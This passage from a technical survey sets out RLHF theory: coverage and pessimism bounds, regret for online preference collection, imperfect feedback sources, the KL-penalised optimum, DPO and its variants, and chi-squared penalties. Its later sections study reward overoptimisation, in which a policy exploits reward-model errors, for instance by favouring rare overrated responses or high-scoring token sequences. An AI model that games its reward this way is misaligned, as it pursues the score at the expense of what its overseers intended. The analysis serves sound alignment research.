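The proof splits suboptimality into the same three brackets as before, with the pessimistic score in place of the reward model's score. If the true weights lie in the confidence set, the pessimistic score does not exceed the true value (up to the baseline), so the troublesome bracket, the one for responses that score well by mistake, is at most zero. The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximises the pessimistic score. Suboptimality is therefore at most the remaining bracket, which is the error on the best policy.

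So the comparisons have to cover the best policy's responses, but not every response that training might discover. If they fail to cover the best policy, the same inequality holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so the pessimistic policy is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well.

The baseline matters because comparisons give information only about differences between responses. If every response shares a feature, its weight can't be learned from comparisons. With $v = 0$, the coefficient $\kappa$ would then be infinite, even though the shared feature doesn't affect which response is chosen. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline.

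No method can do much better in the worst case. For problems in which $\kappa(\pi^*)$ is at most $\Lambda$, Zhu and colleagues prove that every algorithm has a suboptimality of at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem when $n$ is large enough. This lower bound matches the upper bound except for the factor involving $\alpha$. They also simulated the four-response example 100 times at each of several dataset sizes between 10 and 500. The fitted weights converged in the sense of the error bound, but the policy chosen to be optimal under them stayed poor, while the pessimistic policy's suboptimality shrank.

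Nobody can compute the confidence set exactly for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues point to heuristic substitutes and interpret InstructGPT's KL penalty as one, because it keeps the policy near responses like those in the data. This interpretation holds only if the compared responses came from something close to the reference policy, because the penalty measures distance from that policy, while $\kappa$ measures distance from the comparisons.

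### Rankings, sequences and richer rewards

The pairs that Ouyang and colleagues extracted from each ranking are not independent, because if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C. Zhu and colleagues show that splitting rankings into pairs is still sound under the Plackett–Luce model, with an error that still shrinks as $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ now counts rankings. With enough data, fitting the probability of the whole ranking is more efficient. In simulations with three features, it had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine responses than for rankings of four.

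A ranking gives less information than independent comparisons of all its pairs would. If nine responses are about equally good, standard calculations show that ranking them gives as much information about the weights as 12 independent comparisons of random pairs, even though nine responses form 36 pairs. On that basis, InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings were equivalent to at most about 400,000 comparisons. With 4,096 features, an error of 0.1 needs 1.6 million comparisons, so 400,000 would correspond to an error of about 0.2 at best.

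The results extend to sequences of actions if people compare whole trajectories, but $\alpha$ then shrinks exponentially with episode length. Guarantees are harder to obtain if people compare single actions by the total reward that would follow under optimal play. Pessimism requires a lower bound on the value of every policy the learner might adopt, and these comparisons give information only about the optimal one. Zhu and colleagues therefore have a guarantee for this feedback only when the data cover every direction well.

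*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) fills this gap by assuming a soft margin, meaning that near-ties between the best action and the others are rare. It also extends the guarantees from weighted sums of features to general classes of reward function, which can include neural networks. Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear rewards contains a term that does not shrink with more data, and they leave removing it as an open problem. Guarantees for general classes still assume realisability and coverage, which are harder to interpret without a fixed list of features.

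### Collecting comparisons during training

When developers keep collecting comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, the usual measure of success is regret. If the learner uses policy $\pi_t$ in round $t$, its regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big].$$

If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the learner's average shortfall per round does not shrink to zero. If regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, and if it grows as $\log T$, the average shrinks much faster, as $(\log T)/T$.

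New comparisons help only if they concern the right responses. In the four-response example, a learner that always showed people its two highest-scoring responses would show them A and B forever after the unlucky vote, losing about 1 per round and never learning that C and D are better. The classical remedy is optimism, which adds a bonus for uncertainty, whereas pessimism subtracts a discount. Pessimism helps with a fixed dataset because an overrated response stays overrated, but during training the learner can try that response and labellers can expose the mistake. Zhu and colleagues note that a learner interested only in information would compare the pair of responses whose difference in features is least covered by past data.

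With the KL penalty, a learner can do without bonuses or discounts because the best penalised policy is random. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r^*(x,y)/\lambda}$, so every response that the reference policy can produce keeps a positive probability. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves this for a learner that, in each round, fits the reward, adopts the best penalised policy for that fit, and samples responses from it. The learner's regret against the best penalised policy grows only as $\log T$. With a fixed dataset, reaching a suboptimality of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. A version of the result also covers preferences that don't come from a hidden reward.

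The logarithm arises because the penalised objective is flat near its maximum, so a learner's shortfall grows roughly as the square of its error. In the earlier case of two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, with a true reward gap of 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the best penalised policy gives the better response 73% of the time. A learner that overestimates the gap by 0.2 falls short of that policy's objective value by 0.0037. Doubling the overestimate to 0.4 raises the shortfall to 0.0137, nearly four times as much. Since the squared error after $t$ comparisons is of order $1/t$, the sum of the shortfalls over $T$ rounds is of order $\log T$. Without a penalty, the shortfall can be proportional to the error itself, and the sum is then of order $\sqrt{T}$.

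The benchmark is also less demanding than always giving the better response. In the same example, the best penalised policy gives the worse response 27% of the time, which lowers its expected reward by 0.27 per round. A learner with zero regret against this benchmark could therefore still earn 2,700 fewer units of reward over 10,000 rounds than one that always gives the better response.

### Three guarantees from 2026

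Three papers extend these results. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with a broad family of penalties. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) keeps the KL penalty but measures regret by the response with the highest fitted reward. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) allows several sources of feedback, none of them fully accurate.

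| Paper | Regret after $T$ rounds | Benchmark | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | order $\log T$ | best penalised policy under $r^*$ | Bradley–Terry choices; rewards between 0 and 1; finite set of candidate rewards containing $r^*$; reference policy gives every response positive probability; derivative of $f$ is invertible and undefined at zero; exact fitting and optimisation |
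| Kang | bounded for all $T$ | best response under $r^*$ among those the reference policy can give | Bradley–Terry choices; compact set of candidate rewards containing $r^*$, each continuous in the response; every candidate has a unique best response to each prompt, ahead by a fixed margin; exact fitting; sampling from the exact penalised policy |
| Shi and colleagues | order $\sqrt{T/M} + \omega$ for $M$ sources, with known transitions | policy that an ideal judge most often prefers to a reference policy | known, smooth, symmetric link function; bounded reward, linear in known features; votes independent given the pair; each source's total deviation from the ideal judge at most $\omega$, with an upper limit on $\omega$ known in advance; exact optimisation |

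All three benchmarks assume a true reward, or an ideal judge who applies one, and none measures whether people are satisfied with the result.

An f-divergence compares two policies by averaging a convex function $f$ of the ratio of their probabilities, and $f(z) = z\log z$ gives the KL divergence. Wu and colleagues' learner samples one response from its current policy and one from its previous policy, refits the reward and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Their regret bound is of order

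$$\frac{C_f}{\lambda}\; d_T\, \log\frac{NT}{\delta},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $d_T$ is a version of the eluder dimension. The constant $C_f$ is 1 for the KL penalty. It is below 1 for a mixture of KL and chi-squared penalties, which punishes large increases in a response's probability more heavily. In simulations with ten possible responses, the mixture also led to smaller shortfalls. But each penalty defines its own benchmark, so a smaller constant doesn't show that the final policy is better for people.

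Calling the bound logarithmic treats $d_T$ as a constant. Wu and colleagues note that for a reward linear in its features, $d_T$ grows as $\log T$, which makes the bound grow as $(\log T)^2$. Computing the bonus also takes a lot of computation. Their second algorithm avoids the bonus by sampling more often where a small error in the reward would change the policy most. Its shortfall is of order $1/T$, but only in the limit of large $T$, so the result gives no guarantee of how good the policy is after any given number of comparisons.

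### Why bounded regret may still be large

Kang's criterion suits a system that generates several candidate responses and returns the one the reward model ranks highest. The guarantee does not cover the random responses labellers see during training.

The proof relies mainly on the margin, which implies that any reward function that ranks the wrong response first on prompts that matter must differ from $r^*$ by more than a minimum amount. Such a function predicts people's choices noticeably worse than $r^*$ does, and the probability that it still fits the data best falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Summing these probabilities over all rounds gives a finite total. For a fixed dataset sampled from the reference policy, the same argument gives an expected shortfall that is exponentially small in $n$.

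This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' proof that no method can beat $\sqrt{d/n}$ in the worst case. In that worst case, the reward gaps shrink as $n$ grows, so $n$ comparisons are never quite enough to identify the best response reliably. A fixed margin rules this out. The four-response counterexample does not apply because in Kang's setting people compare responses as often as the reference policy produces them.

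Kang's bounds have explicit constants, so a small example can show their scale. Suppose there is one prompt with two responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and the learner knows that one is better by exactly 1 but not which. To guarantee an expected shortfall of at most 0.01 with a fixed dataset, the theorem needs about 41,000 comparisons. Half of these would compare a response with itself, since both responses in each comparison are drawn at random from the reference policy. Counting votes would reach the same target with about 50 comparisons.

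The bound on regret during training is looser. With $\lambda = 1$ it is about 900,000. Regret in each round is at most 1, so the bound is trivially true for roughly the first 900,000 rounds. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the bound exceeds $10^{21}$.

The second figure overstates a real problem. If the first informative vote is wrong, which happens 27% of the time, a learner with $\lambda = 0.1$ then gives the worse response 99.995% of the time. Nearly every later comparison pairs that response with itself. People don't see both responses together again for about 11,000 rounds on average, so the chance of this error adds about 3,000 to the expected regret. The penalty provides exploration without a bonus, but the amount falls exponentially as $\lambda$ shrinks.

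Kang's simulation results look much better than the bounds. With six responses, 25 weights and $\lambda$ between 1/3 and 1, the shortfall was close to zero well before round 100. Kang states that the experiments do not satisfy every assumption, since the candidate rewards include one under which all six responses tie. To find a test problem, Kang drew random problems until one had a margin of at least 0.2 on each of 20,000 prompts, which took 47 draws. If such a margin is rare with six responses, it seems unlikely when any text is a possible response.

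### Several imperfect sources

Laboratories often combine labels from contractors, experts and AI judges. Shi and colleagues ask when more sources help. In each round, the learner produces one trajectory with its own policy and another with a fixed reference policy, and all $M$ sources compare them. Each source's preference probability may differ from that of the ideal judge, but these differences sum to at most $\omega$ over the $T$ rounds.

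When the transition probabilities are known, their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T/M} + \omega$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of features. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than the larger of the two terms. Adding sources averages out random noise but can't remove a deviation that all the sources share.

Over 10,000 rounds with four sources, the noise term is 50. If each source's probability is off by one percentage point in every round, $\omega$ is 100, which is already larger. Raising the number of sources to 100 reduces the noise term to 10 but leaves $\omega$ at 100. An error of fixed size in every round makes $\omega$ proportional to $T$, and then no algorithm can guarantee that the average shortfall shrinks to zero. In the proof, the sources answer by tossing a coin while the ideal judge slightly prefers one action, so no number of answers can reveal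 which action the judge prefers.

Ignoring the deviation can lead to much higher regret than allowing for it. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a standard optimistic learner, which treats all labels as unbiased, has regret of order $\omega\sqrt{T}$. With $\omega = 10$ and 10,000 rounds, that is 1,000, compared with 60 for their algorithm, which allows for deviation. Their algorithm does better because it gives less weight to comparisons about which it was very uncertain, where a small bias has the most influence on the fit.

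When the learner must also learn how its environment behaves, a further term of order $\sqrt{T}$ appears. Extra sources do not reduce this term, because ten people judging the same trajectory still provide only one observation of the environment.

The algorithm needs an upper bound on $\omega$ in advance, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true value is larger. Estimating $\omega$ would require access to the ideal judge. Agreement among the sources can't replace that access, because they may all deviate in the same direction.

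### Checking the conditions for a language model

Some of the conditions are easy to meet. A language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability, so the reference policy gives every possible response a positive probability, unless developers cut off unlikely tokens when sampling. But there are $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and most are so unlikely that nobody will ever see them.

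Assuming a finite set of candidate rewards is also easy to justify but of little use. A reward model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each can represent only finitely many functions, but Wu and colleagues' bound is proportional to the logarithm of their number, which is about 78 billion. The bound also assumes rewards between 0 and 1, which rules out any majority above 73%. Raising that limit allows more lopsided choices, but the number of comparisons needed then grows exponentially again.

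If the reward model has fixed features, a developer can estimate a policy's coverage by computing $\kappa$ from responses sampled from that policy and the embeddings of the compared pairs. The best policy is unknown, so a developer can't compute $\kappa$ for it, but could do so for an existing model and obtain a guarantee relative to that model. In practice, reward-model training usually adjusts the whole network, so the features change along with the weights. Zhu and colleagues list this case among their open questions.

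No test can show that realisability holds. If a larger network predicts new comparisons better than a smaller one, the smaller one did not contain the true reward, but the larger one may not contain it either. The margin assumption fails whenever the best answer has a paraphrase that people like almost as much. Kang suggests reading the margin as a separation between responses that users can tell apart, which is reasonable for choosing among a handful of distinct candidates but does not describe a policy that chooses among all possible texts.

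## What the KL penalty and direct preference optimisation guarantee

Most of the finite-data theorems assume that training finds the exact best policy for the fitted reward. For the KL-penalised objective, that policy has a simple formula. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is derived from this formula and needs no separate reward model. The formula also shows how much damage an error in the reward can do despite the penalty.

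### The best penalised policy

Fix a prompt, leave it out of the notation, and let $\hat r$ be the learned reward. The objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\hat r(y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Now define the policy

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{\hat r(y')/\lambda}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\hat r(y) = \lambda \log\big(\pi_\lambda(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \lambda \log Z$. Substituting this for $\hat r$ turns the objective into

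$$\lambda \log Z - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the unique maximiser.

Ideal training therefore reweights the reference policy. If one response scores 1 point higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of 2.7 when $\lambda = 1$ and by a factor of 22,000 when $\lambda = 0.1$. A finite reward never reduces a response's probability to zero. At $\lambda = 1$, scoring a response 20 points below another divides its odds relative to the other by about 500 million.

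### From the optimum to DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the formula in reverse, to write the reward in terms of the policy. Computing $Z$ would mean summing over every possible response. But $Z$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, so it cancels. The reward model's loss then becomes a loss for the policy itself:

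$$-\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The quantity $\lambda \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the policy's implicit reward. DPO training needs no reinforcement learning and no new samples from the policy. Under ideal conditions, DPO reaches the same policy as two-stage RLHF, which fits a reward model and then optimises a policy against it.

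This agreement doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model to be true. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove it for any preference probabilities for which the loss has a minimiser. The loss of a reward function equals the DPO loss of its best penalised policy, and every policy that keeps all the reference policy's responses possible is the best penalised policy for some reward function. Minimising one loss therefore minimises the other. In full, DPO and two-stage RLHF give the same policy if:

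- the policies that the language model can represent are exactly the best penalised policies for the rewards that the reward model can represent;
- both methods use the same comparisons, reference policy and $\lambda$, and both reach their exact optimum;
- the loss has its minimum at finite rewards;
- the comparisons cover the responses well enough to leave only one minimiser (apart from a constant for each prompt).

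When these conditions hold, DPO has the same guarantees as RLHF and the same errors. In the original DPO experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries of forum posts better than human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons, against 57% for PPO's summaries. These results show that DPO can compete with RLHF in practice, but they don't show that the conditions held.

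### Preferences close to certainty

The condition about finite rewards fails when labellers are unanimous. To explain what goes wrong, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define an objective that contains RLHF and DPO as special cases:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\; y' \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\Big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

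Here $\mu$ is the policy that supplies the alternatives, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function from probabilities to real numbers. The optimum has the same form as before, with the average of $\Psi$ over alternatives in place of the reward. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\Psi(q) = \log(q/(1-q))$, and the Bradley–Terry model holds, this average is $r(x,y)$ minus a constant, so the objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO.

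The log-odds function has no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. If everyone prefers A to B, the log-odds are infinite, and so is the reward gap between A and B. That gap outweighs the KL penalty whatever the value of $\lambda$, so the best policy never gives B.

Small samples make the problem common. If 80% of people prefer A to B, three independent votes will all favour A 51% of the time. With one vote per pair, as in most preference datasets, every observed share is 0 or 1. A policy that could adjust each response separately would then lower its DPO loss indefinitely by pushing the losing response's probability towards zero.

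Two-stage RLHF would have the same problem if developers fully minimised the reward model's training loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it does better in practice because reward models underfit, which keeps the reward gaps finite and the penalty effective. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. Developers can stop training early instead, and a network that shares its weights across prompts can't fit each vote independently, but neither safeguard comes from the penalty.

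Their remedy is to let $\Psi$ be the identity, so that the policy maximises its average win rate against $\mu$. Write $h$ for the difference between the two logarithms in the DPO loss. Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), minimises the average of

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)^2.$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, but IPO's loss is lowest at a finite value of $h$. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and unanimous labellers, IPO gives the preferred response 51% of the time at $\lambda = 10$, 62% at $\lambda = 1$ and 99.3% at $\lambda = 0.1$. DPO tends to 100% in all three cases. Experiments with three possible responses showed the same contrast, though the paper leaves tests on language models to later work. With IPO, $\lambda$ again controls how far the policy moves from the reference, but IPO maximises a win rate instead of the underlying reward.

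### A policy that cannot express the reward

A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so it can't set the probability of each response separately. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that, with unlimited Bradley–Terry data, DPO finds the implicit reward closest to the true one among those the policy can express. Which reward counts as closest depends on how often people compare each pair of responses, as it does for a reward model that can't fit people's preferences.

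Their counterexample has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy has $\theta = 0$, so each response has probability 1/3. Raising A's probability relative to C's necessarily lowers B's probability.

Suppose nearly all comparisons are between A and C. The true reward gap between them is 1 and the policy's implicit gap is $\lambda\theta$, so DPO sets $\theta$ to about $1/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 10$, the probability of A rises to 36.7% and that of B, the best response, falls to 30.1%. Expected reward falls from 1 to 0.97. RLHF with an accurate reward model would move $\theta$ in the opposite direction and raise expected reward to about 1.02. Its expected reward can't fall below the reference policy's here, because the reference policy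 is one of the candidates and has no KL penalty.

If people compare the other two pairs equally often, DPO moves in the wrong direction only when comparisons between A and C make up more than about 65% of the total. If the pairs were sampled from the reference policy, they would be balanced and DPO would move in the right direction. But many developers train on existing datasets whose pairs came from other models, so they can't control the balance.

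Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. A constraint keeps these numbers from affecting the direction in which RLHF would initially move the policy, so they can account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express. Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO approaches the RLHF solution when $\lambda$ is large. In one test, the base model Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. After training on a general preference dataset, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. These results support the method more than the explanation of why it works, since extra parameters could help for other reasons.

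### Coverage with and without new samples

Even a policy that can express the reward needs comparisons that cover the right responses. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs data that covers a wider range of responses than RLHF does. Both methods learn from a fixed set of comparisons, but RLHF also samples new responses from the policy during training and applies the KL penalty to them. DPO controls the policy only on the responses in its dataset.

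Suppose the reference policy produces only responses A and B, and the preference data has no comparisons involving a third response, C. Multiplying the probabilities of A and B by 0.9 leaves the DPO loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on their ratio. If the remaining 10% goes to C, the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, even though DPO is derived from an objective that penalises this divergence. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite, but it could still be very large.

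With RLHF, a limit on the learned reward is enough to limit the divergence. If $\hat r$ always lies between $-R$ and $R$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\lambda}.$$

The proof compares the trained policy with the reference policy. The trained policy can gain at most $2R$ in learned reward over the reference, so an optimal policy's penalty is at most $2R$.

Song and colleagues prove that RLHF's shortfall on the penalised objective is at most of order $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Here $\epsilon$ is the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the reference policy, and $C$ is the largest factor by which any policy within the KL limit can raise the probability of any response. DPO has a similar bound, but its $C$ must cover every policy the model can represent, however far from the reference.

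This doesn't conflict with the three-response counterexample, in which $C$ is only 3. The DPO bound needs realisability as well as coverage, because it assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on the reference policy's responses, and a policy that can't express the reward doesn't meet that condition.

The factor $C$ can be very large even near the reference policy. A policy with a KL divergence of only 0.1 nats (units based on natural logarithms) from the reference can give 1% of its probability to a response that is 22,000 times rarer under the reference. Song and colleagues conjecture that, for this reason, RLHF with a KL penalty has no useful guarantee if the data cover only the best policy. Zhu and colleagues needed explicit pessimism to get a guarantee from a fixed dataset with that coverage.

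To repair DPO, Song and colleagues add a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy, a hybrid method they call HyPO. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from DPO's 69 nats to 49. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44% to 51%, still below published results for PPO.

### One wrong reward

An exact calculation shows how a single error in the reward model can distort the policy despite the KL penalty. A prompt has three possible responses, which the reference policy produces with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the rare response a reward of 5. The formula for the best penalised policy then gives the following results.

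| $\lambda$ | Probability of the good response | Probability of the rare response | Learned reward | True reward | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 2.76 | 0.27 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.95 | 0.01 | 4.48 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the rare response becomes fifty times as common and makes up half of all answers. Learned reward rises from 0.34 to 2.76, while true reward falls from 0.29 to 0.27. With a correct reward model and the same $\lambda$, true reward would have risen to 0.53.

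Only 2% of pairs sampled from the reference policy include the rare response, so ordinary tests would barely detect the error, as with the unlucky vote in Zhu and colleagues' example. Song and colleagues' theorem still holds, but its bound is far larger than any possible loss of true reward, because the root-mean-square error is 0.5 and the policy at $\lambda = 1$ already multiplies one probability by 50.

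Weakening the penalty raises true reward at first and then lowers it, a pattern known as overoptimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) finds the same pattern in another small, exactly solvable model, whose proxy reward also overrates rare, bad outputs. As the penalty weakens in that model, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. The best $\lambda$ lies between the two extremes, but finding it requires some measurement of true reward.

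### Errors that optimisation can survive

Errors in a reward model don't always lead to overoptimisation. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as the true reward $V$ plus an error $X$ and examine what happens as the KL penalty weakens. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The KL penalty works well when the reward model's error is independent of true quality and rarely extreme. Suppose that, over responses from the reference policy, true quality $V$ and error $X$ are independent and normally distributed with standard deviations $s_V$ and $s_X$. The best penalised policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{V/\lambda}e^{X/\lambda}$, up to a constant. Because $X$ is independent of $V$, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of true quality.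 Average true quality therefore rises by $s_V^2/\lambda$, as it would with a perfect reward model. The error only increases the KL divergence from the reference policy, to $(s_V^2 + s_X^2)/(2\lambda^2)$.

Kwa and colleagues prove a more general version in their Theorem 4. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, $V$ has no upper limit, and the learned reward has a continuous distribution, then the expected true reward grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero. In the three-response example, the error depends on quality, because the only overrated response is a bad one.

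The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Suppose a learned reward exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ under the reference policy. Rewards above 10,000 then have a probability of one in 100 million. Raising that to one in 1,000 adds at least 10 to the expected reward, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of about 0.01 nats. With a cutoff of a million and a new probability of one in 100,000, the expected reward again rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats. If the probability of exceeding $x$ were $e^{-x}$ instead, the first of these changes would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

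Theorem 1 in the paper gives the general result that, when the reward is heavy-tailed, for any expected reward and any positive divergence, however small, some policy achieves that reward at that divergence. If the heavy tail comes entirely from errors, such a policy can have a huge learned reward and be no better than the reference policy. The formula for the best penalised policy also fails, because $Z$ is infinite for every $\lambda$. But other policies can also get a high score, and the theorem doesn't show that training finds the ones it describes.

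Strictly speaking, no reward model over texts of limited length is heavy-tailed, because there are finitely many such texts, but extreme scores could still be common enough to matter in practice. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of responses would raise the average score by only about 0.02 while adding 13 nats of KL divergence.

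This suggests that the error is light-tailed too, but Theorem 4 also requires the error to be independent, which the authors think fails in practice. For example, labellers may overrate confident answers most when those answers are wrong. Clipping the reward removes heavy tails but doesn't make the error independent. In the three-response example, the highest reward was only 5.

### Alternatives to the KL penalty

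Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for a reward learned from limited data. When a response becomes 50 times as common, the KL penalty on it is $\lambda \log 50$, or $3.9\lambda$. They propose a chi-squared penalty, which is proportional to the ratio itself. For a policy $\pi$, it is $\lambda$ times

$$\mathcal{C}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

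This quantity is also a coverage coefficient. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,|\hat r - r^*|\,\big] \le \sqrt{\mathcal{C}(\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]}.$$

The left side is the average error on the trained policy's own responses, and the last factor is the error on responses like those in the training data. In the three-response example at $\lambda = 1$, $\mathcal{C}$ is 25 and the mean squared error is 0.25, so the average error can be at most 2.51, and it is actually 2.50. Penalising $\mathcal{C}$ therefore limits how much the reward model's error can grow during training, so it is a form of pessimism that needs no confidence set.

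Huang and colleagues make a one-line change to a DPO-style loss, replacing $\log z$, where $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with $z + \log z$. They also clip the resulting difference in rewards. Their method, χPO, corresponds to a sum of chi-squared and KL penalties, which Wu and colleagues later studied with repeated data collection. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the ideal policy can make a response at most $1 + R/\lambda$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy. With the KL penalty alone, the limit is $e^{R/\lambda}$. For $R = 5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the limits are 6 and about 148, respectively.

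In the three-response example, the mixed penalty at $\lambda = 1$ lets the rare response rise only to 4%, and true reward increases to 0.39. A fairer comparison uses the best $\lambda$ for each penalty, which gives a true reward of 0.37 with the KL penalty and 0.71 with the mixture. The mixture does better because, when the penalty is weak enough for the policy to strongly favour the good response, the rare response is only 25 times as common as it was originally.

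The general guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry choices between pairs sampled from the reference policy, with true rewards between 0 and $R$. The set $\Pi$ of available policies must contain the best policy under the mixed penalty, and differences in implicit reward must not exceed a limit $V$. For any chosen policy $\pi$, there is then a $\lambda$ with which χPO satisfies, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

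$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le K\,V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{C}(\pi)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $K$ is a fixed constant. With enough data, the trained policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that the reference covers well. That includes the reference policy itself, for which $\mathcal{C}$ is 1. DPO's known guarantees depend instead on the worst-covered policy in $\Pi$.

Like other Bradley–Terry bounds, this one grows exponentially with $R$. At $R = 5$, the factor $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000, and the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of that factor. The best $\lambda$ also depends on unknown quantities. A default choice works for all comparison policies at once, but the bound then grows with $\mathcal{C}$ instead of $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}}$.

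No penalty based on rarity helps when the reward model overrates a common response. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* includes such a case, in which even a restricted one-parameter family of policies reached a proxy reward of 0.87 with a true reward of only 0.04. More comparisons would normally correct an error on a common response, but not if the labellers make the same mistake.

### Measured overoptimisation

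Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they replaced the labellers with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response it scored higher. They fitted proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to 90% of these labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

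They used two methods of optimisation. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ for the square root of the divergence, and $a$ and $b$ for constants fitted separately for each method, the gold scores followed

$$d\,(a - b\,d) \ \text{ for best-of-}n, \qquad d\,(a - b \log d) \ \text{ for reinforcement learning.}$$

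Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, and larger proxies gave higher peaks. The experimenters chose this curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The formulas describe data, and no theorem implies them.

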